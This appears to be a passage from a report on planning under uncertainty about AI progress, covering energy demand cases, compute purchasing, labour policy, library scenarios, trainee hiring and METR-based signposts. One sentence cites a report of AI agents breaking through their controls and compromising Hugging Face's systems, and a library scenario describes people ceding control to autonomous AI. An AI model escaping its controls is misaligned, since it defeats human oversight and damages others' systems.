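| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for training at work; tax incentives for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate disruption, with measurable job losses and falling wages | Support for workers who lose their jobs to automation, at first about $700 million a year; taxes on AI use or computing power |
| Faster change, possibly with dramatic job losses | Public investment funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low tax on business wealth |

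Anthropic presented these as ideas for further study, not necessarily as its own positions. The grouping lets people who disagree about AI's future agree on the first row and postpone the more drastic measures until they are needed. But faster permits are a questionable entry in that row. In a plateau, new power lines could still serve homes and factories, but data centres might be half empty. Anthropic would also benefit directly from faster permits, because it needs the infrastructure.

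A more serious problem is that the policies for the fastest scenario may take the longest to work. If a government sets up an investment fund only after AI companies have become very valuable, it will pay much more for their shares, and citizens who have lost their jobs will wait years for a useful return.

Anthropic partly addressed this in a fuller framework in June 2026, which links three tiers of policy to the unemployment rate. It proposes investment accounts for all working-age Americans and puts them in the lowest tier, because the accounts must start before the disruption is visible. At an annual return of 5%, $1,000 grows by about $630 in ten years but about $100 in two. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not make up for permanent job losses that came soon, so governments would need to combine them with income support.

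The economics behind such groupings is also incomplete. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the company's newer economic model calculates output without accounting for whether people could afford to buy it. The model also leaves out policy responses, financial disruption and catastrophic risks. Planners who took their payoffs from it would probably underestimate the losses in the fastest scenario, where mass unemployment could sharply reduce spending.

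A policy that looks safe in every scenario may still do harm in some. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by strengthening the link between having a job and having an income. For example, a tax credit for firms that keep their staff could support workers through a two-year downturn. If demand for human labour never recovered, the same credit would spend public money on jobs that firms no longer needed, without helping the unemployed. A government that introduces such a credit should set an end date from the start.

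## Using the cases to commit money

Power lines and many power plants take years to build, so the people who pay for them have to guess how much AI the world will use long before anyone can know. AI developers have the same problem when they order computing power, as do finance ministries when they forecast tax revenue, and all of them have to turn a scenario into a sum of money.

### The International Energy Agency's four cases

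The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published four cases for data centres in *Energy and AI* in April 2025. According to the report, data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total. Servers with the specialised chips that most AI runs on accounted directly for only 15% of that, but their electricity use was growing fastest.

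The Base Case starts with the number of servers that the industry expects to ship up to 2028 and continues that trend. The agency then estimates how much power each server needs, how hard it works and how much cooling it requires. The other three cases change some of these assumptions. The table gives each case's electricity demand in TWh, as IEA (2025) projects it:

| Case | Use of AI and other digital services | Supply and efficiency | 2030 | 2035 |
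|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Grows faster than in the Base Case | Chip supply adapts quickly; data centres move to where power is available and generate more of their own | 1,260 | 1,720 |
| Base | Follows industry projections | Current regulations; efficiency keeps improving | 945 | 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same as in the Base Case | Software, chips and cooling improve faster | 800 | 970 |
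| Headwinds | Grows more slowly; companies struggle to make money from AI, and investors pull back | Local bottlenecks and tight supply chains delay construction | 670 | 700 |

These cases vary how much people use AI and how efficiently it runs but leave its capability open, so they do not correspond to the four AI cases. In the High Efficiency Case, people use as much AI as in the Base Case, but with 230 TWh less electricity in 2035. In Headwinds, people continue to use more digital services after 2030, but electricity demand levels off because the equipment becomes more efficient. Something similar happened between 2005 and 2015, when internet traffic grew by more than 25% a year and data centres' electricity use by only 3%.

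Lift-Off is not an upper limit either. Demand in that case grows by about 20% a year until 2030 but only 6% a year after that. If the faster rate continued, data centres would use about 3,200 TWh in 2035, nearly twice the highest figure in the table. A planner who wants to test a grid against an intelligence explosion would therefore need a fifth case.

It is hard to say how much electricity that case should include. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple text query. If a user switched to tasks that needed a thousand times more energy, three years of tenfold improvements would only return consumption to its starting level.

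### What changed in 2026

The central projection for demand in 2030 has hardly changed. The update puts it at 950 TWh, and the *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's main annual report, put it at about 1,000 TWh in November 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The *Outlook* figure is 55 TWh higher than the 2025 Base Case, whereas Headwinds and Lift-Off are 590 TWh apart in 2030.

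One year of data also fits the Base Case fairly well. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The Base Case implies average growth of 15% a year, and Headwinds implies about 8%. This is some evidence against Headwinds, but that case depends on investors losing confidence, which could still happen.

The top of the range has changed more. In *The IEA Weighs in* (currentclimatedp), an energy analyst who reviewed the 2025 report before publication calls the near-term cut to Lift-Off the only significant revision. The IEA says shortages of chips, memory and electrical equipment make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, even though developers are proposing more projects. It adds that investment in removing those bottlenecks could push demand above its earlier projections after 2030. The range has therefore narrowed for the years before 2030, when planners can change little,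 but may have widened for the later years they are planning for now.

The three main scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook* differ in energy and climate policy (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*). One includes only policies already in force, another adds firmly developed plans, and the last works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050. A country could follow any of these policies whether AI progress is fast or slow, so the scenarios do not replace the 2025 cases.

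Developers' plans imply much more growth, though the agency does not expect them to build everything they have proposed. In some of the main markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market's current peak demand, according to the Chinese news report *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (东方财富网, 2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly Britain's peak demand. In the Base Case, data centres use about 48% of the electricity they would use at full power all year. At that rate, 50 GW would use about 210 TWh a year, or two-fifths of the growth the agency expects between 2025 and 2030.

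### From a global range to one power line

Companies can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight in advanced economies. If work on both started in December 2026, the data centre could take until the end of 2029 and the line until the end of 2034. The grid company therefore needs to know how much power data centres will need in the 2030s, but the developer knows only which projects it plans for the next few years.

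Suppose a region has 1% of the world's data centre demand and keeps that share. Its data centres drew about 0.55 GW on average in 2025. By 2035, they would draw 0.8 GW in Headwinds, 1.1 GW in High Efficiency, 1.4 GW in the Base Case and 2.0 GW in Lift-Off. The grid company can build for 0.8 GW straight away, because demand reaches that level in every case. For the further 1.2 GW needed in Lift-Off, it can secure land and permits now, since they cost much less than a line, and order equipment when developers sign contracts.

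The plan's weak point is that it assumes the region will keep its share. Nearly half of American data centre capacity is in five clusters. A region this small might attract a single 1 GW campus or lose it to a neighbour, which would matter more than the 0.6 GW difference between Headwinds and the Base Case. The grid company can use global cases to judge how uncertain the whole market is, but it has to talk to developers to find out what they will build locally.

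Applications for grid connections are a poor substitute for those conversations. Developers often request a bigger connection than they initially need and fill the building with servers gradually, and some projects never go ahead. The IEA recommends that grid companies reform their queues and that technology companies disclose more about their demand. A deposit that developers lose if they withdraw would also discourage speculative applications, although it could shut out smaller companies.

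Grid companies can build less by offering non-firm connections, which let them cut a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. In return, the customer gets connected sooner. If a data centre gave up 30% of its power for 100 hours a year, it would lose only about 0.3% of its annual electricity. Even that can be expensive, because an AI data centre costs ten times as much to build for its size as an aluminium smelter, and its owner wants to keep it busy. Batteries, backup generators or spare servers could cover some of those hours.

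Somebody still has to pay if the expected demand doesn't appear. For example, a grid company might build a $600 million line for three data centres, and two of the developers might then cancel. If customers share the cost of unused lines, local households and businesses have to pay up to $400 million. Making each developer pay its $200 million share whether or not it uses the line seems fairer, since developers know more than households about how much AI they expect to sell. It also gives developers a reason to apply only for the power they need.

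Developers who cannot wait for a line may generate their own power. The agency estimates that reliable on-site gas generation requires 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs, so a 100-megawatt site would need 130 to 170 megawatts. Gas turbines are also in short supply, and some orders may not arrive until after 2030. With on-site power, the developer rather than the grid company has to guess future demand, and the guess is no easier.

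### Shell's scenarios for energy and AI

Shell took a broader view in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, published in January 2025 and subtitled "Energy and Artificial Intelligence". In the Surge scenario, AI raises productivity and speeds up economic growth, which increases demand for energy. In Archipelagos, countries put their own security first, and trade and cooperation suffer. Horizon starts from the goal of net-zero emissions in 2050 and works backwards, as the IEA's net-zero scenario does.

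Shell's scenarios cover AI's effect on energy use across the whole economy, whereas the IEA's four cases cover only data centres. The wider effect matters more to a company selling oil and gas. The IEA has since estimated the effect that drives Shell's Surge scenario, and finds that faster economic growth from AI could leave world energy demand 1 to 4% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The increase is small because most of the extra growth comes from services in rich countries, and services use relatively little energy. The agency finds that energy policy and technology make a much larger difference.

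Shell's three scenarios are a poor test of how the pace of AI progress matters, because politics and climate policy also differ between them. A planner who compared Surge with Archipelagos could not tell how much of the difference came from AI. Shell also states that its scenarios are separate from its strategy and business plans. Although the company evidently took AI seriously in 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether the scenarios changed its spending.

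### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

AI developers face a problem like the grid company's, but a mistake could bankrupt them. They have to commit to data centres and chips years before they know what customers will pay for the models that run on them. If they order too little, they have to turn customers away and train smaller models, and if they order too much, they still have to pay for capacity they don't need.

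Anthropic's Dario Amodei described this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. The company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, and that being wrong by a single year would be enough to cause it. He expected extremely capable AI within a few years but was much less sure how quickly it would bring in money, since customers need time to adopt it.

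A smaller invented example shows how this works. A developer earns $10 billion in 2026 and expects its revenue to triple each year, to $30 billion in 2027 and $90 billion in 2028. Each dollar spent on compute can support $1.50 of revenue, so it would need $60 billion of compute in 2028, which it has to order now. It could also place a cautious order for $25 billion, which would limit its revenue to $37.5 billion. If growth arrives a year late, revenue in 2028 is only $30 billion. The table shows the profit or loss in 2028, ignoring all other costs:

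| Compute ordered for 2028 | Growth on time | Growth a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $30 billion | −$30 billion |
| $25 billion | $12.5 billion | $5 billion |

Let p be the probability that growth arrives on time. The large order has an expected value of 60p − 30, and the cautious one 7.5p + 5. The large order is better when 52.5p is greater than 35, or when p is above two-thirds.

Even then, the developer might not survive to collect the profit. In the late case, it needs $30 billion in 2028, three times what it earned in 2026. If revenue reaches $90 billion in 2029 and the compute still costs $60 billion, the developer can earn the money back. But lenders in 2028 would see only that it had missed its target by two-thirds, and they would have to decide whether the growth was delayed or would never come.

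The faster a developer expects to grow, the more a delay costs. If a company expects its revenue to grow 20% in a year and that growth comes a year late, its revenue will be 17% below plan. The shortfall is 67% if it expected revenue to triple, and 90% if it expected tenfold growth. So a developer can believe that AI is improving very quickly and still have good reason to limit its orders.

A developer could try to sell compute it doesn't need. This would work if its product had failed while demand for AI stayed strong, especially during a shortage. It would work badly if customers everywhere were adopting AI more slowly than expected, because other developers would be selling at the same time.

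Growth was not delayed in 2026. Todd calculated that revenue was growing eightfold a year, so a developer that ordered cautiously may have lost sales. That does not make the caution a mistake, because the developer had to order before it knew how fast revenue would grow.

### Why the largest companies worry about spending too little

Heads of large technology companies have argued that under-investing is the greater danger. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors so in July 2024, pointing out that the company could use spare data centres for its other services. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but the risk of building too slowly was higher.

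Much of their disagreement with Amodei comes from how large a loss each company can bear. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. A $30 billion loss on compute would hurt it but not threaten its existence. For such a company, the expected value of an order matters more than the worst outcome, and the main danger may be losing customers to a rival that built more.

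Their reasoning is weaker for the industry as a whole. Suppose four companies each build enough for 40% of the market because none wants to fall behind. Each decision may be sensible for the company that makes it, but together they have built for 160% of the market, and more than a third of their capacity has no customers.

The largest companies' advantage is also shrinking. The biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. The IEA reports that data centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own resources alone, so they also depend on lenders and other investors. A company that borrows to build has to convince those investors every year, much as a smaller AI developer does.

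### Scenarios for growth and for a market fall

Finance ministries and central banks have to plan for both the economic benefits of AI and the possibility that investors lose their money. Korinek's 2023 scenarios for the International Monetary Fund's magazine address the benefits. AGI arrives in two of them, after 20 years in one and 5 in the other. Korinek treats work as tasks of varying complexity that computers take over from the simplest upwards, so wages collapse when people run out of more complex tasks to move into.

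The difference between 5 and 20 years affects decisions a finance ministry has to make now. A government that depends on income tax might have time to change its tax system gradually over 20 years, while with only 5 it would have to start before wages had fallen. But the scenarios cover output and wages, so a central bank cannot use them to work out what would happen to lenders if AI companies' share prices fell.

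In its *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026, the Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year. If AI raised productivity sooner than expected, growth could be up to 0.3 percentage points higher in 2026 and 0.1 to 0.8 points higher each year in the medium term. If AI share prices fell moderately and borrowing became harder, growth would be 0.4 points lower, or about 2.9%.

These figures look small beside Korinek's scenarios because they cover a much shorter period and don't include AGI. The medium-term gain would build up over five years, leaving the world economy between 0.5 and 4% larger, but a market fall could do damage within months. A government should therefore avoid committing the gain to permanent spending before it arrives, while a bank regulator needs to prepare for the fall in advance.

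How much harm a fall in value does depends on who supplied the money. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lenders provide $8 billion of that, and its value then drops by 30%. The owners lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders could lose another $1 billion. If the owners had paid for all of it themselves, they would have lost $3 billion and no bank would have been affected. The IEA describes a shift towards borrowing, which makes the source of the money more important to regulators. They can ask banks how much they have lent against data centres without first deciding how fast AI will improve.

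### When AI improves but investors lose money

AI share prices can fall while the technology improves, so a fall does not by itself show that a plateau has begun. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, and competition can pass the benefits of better AI to customers through lower prices. If the price of an AI task falls tenfold and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue halves. Developers could then struggle to repay their debts, even with better models and more customers.

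This happened with the internet. The Nasdaq index, which includes many American technology companies, fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Yet the electricity use of American data centres almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to the IEA. Many investors had correctly predicted that the internet would grow but misjudged which companies would profit and when.

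AI share prices and AI progress have already moved in opposite directions briefly. TechCentral.ie reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's valuation had fallen back below $2 trillion after a strong stock market debut. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up came out the same month. A small fall after a debut is weak evidence about the long term, but it would have been a mistake to take it as a sign of a technical slowdown.

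Conversely, profits could rise in a plateau if firms kept finding new uses for the same models. Developers could stop paying for ever larger training runs, and their existing chips would stay useful for longer. A pension fund might do better in that future than in one where rapid progress made each model obsolete within months.

Progress and returns affect each other over time, because investors who have lost money may stop paying for the compute that progress needs. Suppliers might cut back too, since the share prices of gas turbine and electrical equipment makers have become more closely tied to AI. A grid company that saw AI shares fall would have good reason to expect fewer new data centres over the next few years. It would have much less reason to cancel the permits for a line due to open in 2034, because investment could recover by then and the company would have to reapply.

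## Planning for staff, skills and services

An employer who takes on a trainee in 2027 may wait four years for the trainee to qualify fully. Like a grid company, the employer has to commit before anyone knows how fast AI will improve. Consultancies, business schools and international bodies have published plenty of advice for such employers, but very few employers have published what they decided after using scenarios.

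### Workforce readiness as an uncertainty

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) draws on workshops with companies' chief strategy officers. The first of its two axes, AI advancement, is the pace and scale of progress in what AI can do and how independently it works. The second, workforce readiness, is how many workers have the skills an AI-driven economy needs.

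| Scenario | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | Work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Many occupations have disappeared; some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees" |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Technology does over half of all tasks, and close to 90% in the most exposed sectors |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | An AI bubble has burst; people use AI for particular tasks, and over 40% of skills have changed |
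| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Firms automate to cover staff shortages; early-career jobs shrink, and skilled trades gain value |

The Forum also reports a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 executives. About 54% expected AI to displace many jobs, and 24% expected it to create many. While 45% expected higher profit margins, only 12% expected higher wages.

Employers can influence readiness, which is unusual for a scenario axis. A manager can do nothing about the speed of AI progress, but the two exponential scenarios differ mainly in how well people adapt, which gives the manager a reason to start training staff now.

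The drawback is that the scenarios now contain part of the plan. The British government avoided this problem by leaving new UK policies out of its scenarios. An employer cannot use Supercharged Progress to test whether training works, because the scenario already assumes the training worked. One company also has little effect on the whole workforce. A firm with 500 staff could train all of them and still end up in The Age of Displacement, with customers who have lost their jobs. It should keep its own training in the plan and use the scenarios to describe how ready everyone else is.

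Readiness is also hard to observe, as the Forum notes that no standard global measure of AI literacy exists. Its table of indicators shows only whether each one would rise or fall, so an employer can't take staffing numbers from it. The first students to enter a redesigned four-year degree in 2026 would graduate in 2030, so the Supercharged Progress scenario depends on retraining people who already have jobs. Even with retraining, wages fall steeply in most sectors in that scenario, so the skills help people find work but don't protect their pay.

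### Advice meant for every future

The World Economic Forum recommends nine "no-regret" strategies:

- Run small experiments and expand the ones that work.
- Plan technology and staffing together.
- Invest in collaboration between people and AI, including work done by AI agents.
- Invest in data and its governance.
- Anticipate which skills will be scarce.
- Build trust in new technology.
- Prepare for different effects on different occupations and markets.
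- Form teams in which older workers learn about AI from younger ones.
- Work with partners such as universities and suppliers.

Most of these are sensible, but they are too general to fail a stress test. Companies could have some regrets about the more specific ones. In Stalled Progress, the Forum lists overcommitting to AI among the main risks and advises companies to build up financial reserves, which would leave less money for new systems for AI agents. Small experiments suit that scenario but might be too slow in The Age of Displacement, where rivals are racing to automate. The advice on mixed-age teams depends on the company still hiring young people.

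The Forum is more useful where its advice differs between scenarios. For the Age of Displacement scenario, it suggests using several AI suppliers and reserving some decisions for people. For the Co-Pilot Economy scenario, it recommends more training and more movement between jobs within the company.

Others have chosen different uncertainties. The consultancy Deloitte asks whether the gains from AI agents will spread widely or go to a few companies, and whether employers will treat agents like staff, with IDs and defined roles, or as technology in the background. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026) tells chief executives to plan for futures ranging from superintelligence in 2027 to a political movement to shut AI down. A shutdown is a useful addition because it could cause a plateau, and the Forum's set has no plateau scenario. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026),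 written for business leaders at Wharton, starts from recent conflicting signals, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

All of this is published advice. Companies have good reasons to keep their own decisions private, since a plan to stop hiring graduates would alarm staff and help competitors. Universities have less reason for secrecy, and their libraries have left a better record of their decisions.

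### How research libraries built and used their scenarios

More than 300 members of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI), both based in the United States, contributed to their scenario planning through focus groups, workshops and interviews (ARL/CNI, 2024). Representatives of a 13-member task force then chose four scenarios for 2035. Each scenario covers 17 topics, from digital literacy to the scholarly record, and follows the same fictional character, the director of a foundation that funds research.

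The speed of AI progress is not one of the axes. The first is intentionality, or how far the people who design AI anticipate society's needs. The second is adaptation, which combines how widely society adopts AI with how well it copes. ARL and CNI later renamed three of the scenarios, which are now:

- **Democratized and Socially Integrated AI:** Careful design and open access to knowledge greatly extend what researchers can do.
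- **Consumer-Oriented AI:** Most advances go into consumer products, and research changes relatively little.
- **Laissez-Faire AI:** People adopt biased or faulty systems in a hurry and lose trust in them.
- **Autonomous AI:** AI becomes an increasingly independent research partner, and people give up control, partly without noticing.

*Strategic Implications of AI Futures for Research Libraries* (Estlund and Hudson Vitale, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in Washington in December 2024. Library leaders first discussed changes they were already seeing. They then split into one group per scenario, and each group proposed strategies for its scenario. The facilitator combined the proposals, participants rated them for impact and effort, and each group ranked them for its scenario. Strategies that ranked highly in several scenarios counted as "robust".

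Ranking strategies is weaker than stress-testing them, because a high rank shows that a group liked a strategy, but not that anyone looked for ways it could fail. The participants were also rating their own side's ideas, and no proposal scored below 2 out of 5 for impact. The effort ratings were more informative, because the strategies with the highest impact tended to need the most work. One exception was using AI to make special collections easier to search and use, which participants expected to bring a large benefit for less effort.

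The University of Delaware's library, museums and press used the same scenarios at a half-day retreat for senior managers in February 2025. According to Hudson Vitale and Johnson (2026), the managers identified ten priorities and three main actions: train staff in AI, work with other parts of the university, and keep a welcoming place for people to meet in person. Scenarios concerned only with AI capability might not have prompted the last of these, which is a decision about services. Participants concluded that people would still value human contact even if AI became dominant.

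### Which decisions came from the scenarios

Estlund and Hudson Vitale later searched public sources for library projects that matched the workshop's strategies. They call the results a lower bound because libraries rarely publish contract terms, security measures or unfinished trials. But a match does not show that the scenarios led to the project, and some projects predate the scenarios.

| Recorded action | Connection with the scenarios |
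|---|---|
| Colorado State University's system set up an AI task force co-chaired by library deans | The university announced it in April 2024, a month before the scenarios came out |
| Delaware began testing a chatbot for simple library questions | It started in 2024, before the retreat |
| Delaware is drafting an AI training plan for all library staff | It carries out one of the retreat's three actions |
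| Stony Brook University's libraries created a Director of AI post | It matches a workshop strategy, but there is no evidence of a direct link |
| Colorado State persuaded a publisher to change the AI terms of a subscription | Its dean of libraries worked on the scenarios, but the dispute could have arisen without them |

Delaware's training plan has the clearest connection to the scenarios. It will also make room for staff who are critical of AI. But a university library might well have trained its staff without first considering scenarios for 2035. Stronger evidence that the scenarios influenced decisions would be a project that managers cancelled, or a post they left empty, because it failed in one of them.

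Other libraries continue to use the scenarios. ARL/CNI's *Futurescape Libraries* (2025) is a toolkit for running similar workshops. Price's *Video Recording of Yesterday’s Research Libraries UK (RLUK) Forum* (2026) shows that British libraries discussed the scenarios in March 2026, but not what they decided.

### How the library scenarios have aged

In early 2026, Estlund and Hudson Vitale judged that intentionality and adaptation were still the best axes for distinguishing the futures. They thought that widely used AI systems were moving towards weaker safeguards, which made Laissez-Faire AI and Autonomous AI the more likely guides to the near term in the United States and Canada. Stricter rules might lead to a different future in Europe. Both had helped to develop the scenarios, so their assessment was not independent. They also informally weighted the scenarios by likelihood, although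 ARL and CNI had asked users to focus on plausibility instead of probability.

Consumer-Oriented AI seems to have held up worst. In it, AI has a limited effect on research, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic, at least for research on AI itself.

Several practical problems arose that the workshop's strategies did not fully cover. Bots collecting training data crashed library websites. Suppliers added AI features to databases that libraries already subscribed to, so libraries got the features without deciding to buy them. Research funders tightened their rules on disclosing AI use, and AI agents began to act across several systems at once.

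A library could face most of these problems even if AI never improved again. The review therefore adds strategies that depend little on the speed of progress, such as listing every AI feature in subscribed products and deciding which records an agent may change without human approval. It also proposes device-free quiet rooms and staffed studios for working with AI.

### Whether to keep hiring junior staff

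In the library workshop, hiring advice varied with the scenario. The Democratized AI group wanted more AI specialists and a review of every vacancy. The Consumer-Oriented AI group wanted to turn subject librarians into partners in AI-supported research. The Laissez-Faire group wanted to hire people who learn quickly, and the Autonomous group wanted software engineers. The shared strategy was to write flexible job descriptions, which lets a library postpone some of these choices. A later group proposed giving at least 20% of new posts to people with AI expertise.

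Employers still have to decide whether to keep taking on beginners. Suppose an engineering firm has 40 senior engineers and four leave each year. It hires eight trainees a year. Half leave before they qualify, and the other four qualify after four years and replace the senior engineers who left. If the firm hires no trainees in 2027 and 2028, nobody qualifies in 2031 or 2032. By the end of 2032 it has 32 senior engineers, and each has to do 25% more work to cover the same workload.

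The firm could recruit experienced engineers from outside instead. Let c be the net cost of each trainee, after subtracting the value of their work, and s the extra cost of recruiting one senior engineer. Eight trainees cost 8c and save 4s if the firm turns out to need the four who qualify. If the probability of needing them is p, hiring trainees pays when 4sp is greater than 8c, or:

p > 2c/s

| Net cost of each trainee | Recruiting a senior costs £50,000 extra | Recruiting a senior costs £100,000 extra |
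|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | Above 60% | Above 30% |
| £25,000 | Never | Above 50% |

AI can change both costs. If it does the routine work that trainees used to do, their work is worth less and c rises. If other firms respond by hiring fewer trainees, experienced engineers become scarce and s rises too. A firm that considers only the rise in c may stop training engineers just as experienced ones are becoming more valuable.

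In a plateau, p is high unless the firm can get much more out of existing tools. It is also high if progress is slow, although job losses among junior staff, as in the British Slow Burn scenario, may make it harder for beginners to get useful experience. If progress remains exponential, p depends on whether AI still needs experienced people to judge its work. An intelligence explosion could make the whole intake unnecessary.

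In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" economic scenario, which matches the median answers in their survey of American adults, cognitive employment falls by 4%. For this firm, that would mean losing fewer than two of 40 senior posts. Since 16 senior engineers would leave over four years anyway, it would still need to replace about 14 of them. In the "extreme" scenario, unemployment is so high that experienced engineers should be easy to recruit. If s fell to £20,000, even trainees at the lower cost would never pay for themselves.

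| Choice | Plateau | Slow | Exponential | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring | Keep the usual intake | Keep it, with more supervised work on real projects | Hire fewer and review the number each year | Stop once the need has clearly gone |
| Senior hiring | Replace leavers | Replace leavers | Review each vacancy | Hire only for work that still needs people |
| Training | Improve skill with current tools | Update courses yearly | Teach people to check AI's work, and update courses every few months | Help staff move to other work |

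A smaller intake is a reasonable compromise when managers cannot agree on the case. If the firm hires four trainees a year in 2027 and 2028 instead of none, it will have 36 senior engineers at the end of 2032, and each will have to do about 11% more work. Hiring some trainees also keeps supervisors who know how to train people, which would make it easier to return to a full intake in 2029.

Training is easier to adjust than hiring if managers review it often enough. In the plan described by Estlund and Hudson Vitale, a library maps staff tasks in the first three months, sets out the skills each role needs by the sixth month, tries two to five AI-assisted workflows within a year, and carries out a full review in the second year. That schedule would work well in a plateau. If progress remains exponential, parts of the plan could be out of date before the review, a risk it shares with the year-long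 retraining course.

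## Watching for signs and revising the cases

An engineering firm that plans to stop hiring trainees once it clearly no longer needs them should decide beforehand what evidence would show this. Otherwise its managers may keep hiring out of habit, or stop after one alarming headline. A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that the world is moving towards one scenario. A usable signpost has an indicator, a threshold, a date for checking the indicator and a decision that follows if the threshold is reached. For the school fair, the indicator is the forecast chance of rain, the threshold might be 50%, the date is Thursday evening, and the decision is to move the stalls indoors.

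The threshold has to allow for the time the decision takes to carry out, so it should be lower when AI is progressing faster. Suppose the insurance claims company needs seven months to prepare its second stage of automation, which requires AI that can handle 80-hour projects. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the company should start preparing when AI can handle 40-hour projects. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, it should start when AI can handle 20-hour projects.

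### A sign for each case

Press coverage of METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the time horizon, which is a tenfold rise in a year. If each doubling took 30% longer than the last, as in the OECD's slow case, the horizon would rise about 4.5-fold in a year. If each took 10% less time than the last, it would rise about 21-fold.

The exponential case also needs a sign that AI has not reached AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

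The claims company could use these signposts:

| Case | Indicator and threshold | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The horizon on an unchanged set of tasks less than doubles in a year | November 2027 | Extend the contract for current tools and postpone the second stage |
| Slow | The same horizon rises two- to sevenfold | November 2027 | Start the second stage and review the plan yearly |
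| Exponential | The same horizon rises seven- to fifteenfold, but no model meets Epoch's employee standard | November 2027 | Start the second and third stages, with staff checking the AI's work |
| Explosion | Outside assessors find progress at two developers at least three times as fast as before October 2025 | June 2027 | Have the board cost the remaining stages |

The plateau signpost is the easiest to misread, because missing measurements look like a lack of progress. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. A single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and developers may keep their best models private. Before the company concludes that AI has stalled, it should confirm that METR has tested new models from several developers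 and that those models still fail some of the test's tasks.

A change of test could wrongly trigger the signpost for slow progress. METR's estimates were about 12 hours in February 2026 and about a working week in November, but the November estimate used a new set of tasks. Calculating a doubling time from these two estimates gives just over five months, which looks like a slowdown from 3.6 months. The company should compare only results from the same set of tasks.

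Epoch's standard is useful for the exponential case, but it concerns research rather than insurance. The company would learn more by giving each new model 100 closed claims and having experienced staff mark the results without knowing who or what produced them. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so a chart alone can't show whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". The company's test avoids this problem because it only needs to show whether AI settles claims as well as staff do.

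The explosion signpost depends on access that developers can refuse. Mowshowitz gives the interval around METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic as roughly 1.3 to 3, so a central estimate of three would be a marked change. But Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the published assessment to avoid helping other developers go faster, and that reason will become stronger as progress speeds up. If no second developer gives assessors access by June 2027, the company will have learned nothing about whether an explosion has begun.

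### The OECD's curves against METR's results

The Government Office for Science puts the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, and on 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. On 5 March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours. For November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

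The table compares these results with the OECD's four growth rules, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025. The working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Date | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| April 2026 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 17 hours |
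| November 2026 | 5 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours | About 40 hours |
| November 2027 | 5 hours | 17 hours | 33 hours | 56 hours | – |

METR's results are well above every curve. The accelerating curve does not reach 40 hours until September 2027, so the reported figure is about ten months ahead of it.

Planners could not have used the February result to tell which of the four scenarios they were in. All four begin with a seven-month doubling, so they barely differ until March 2026. Even in November, the slow and accelerating curves are only about three hours apart. Planners can tell the scenarios apart only once the curves differ by more than the likely measurement error.

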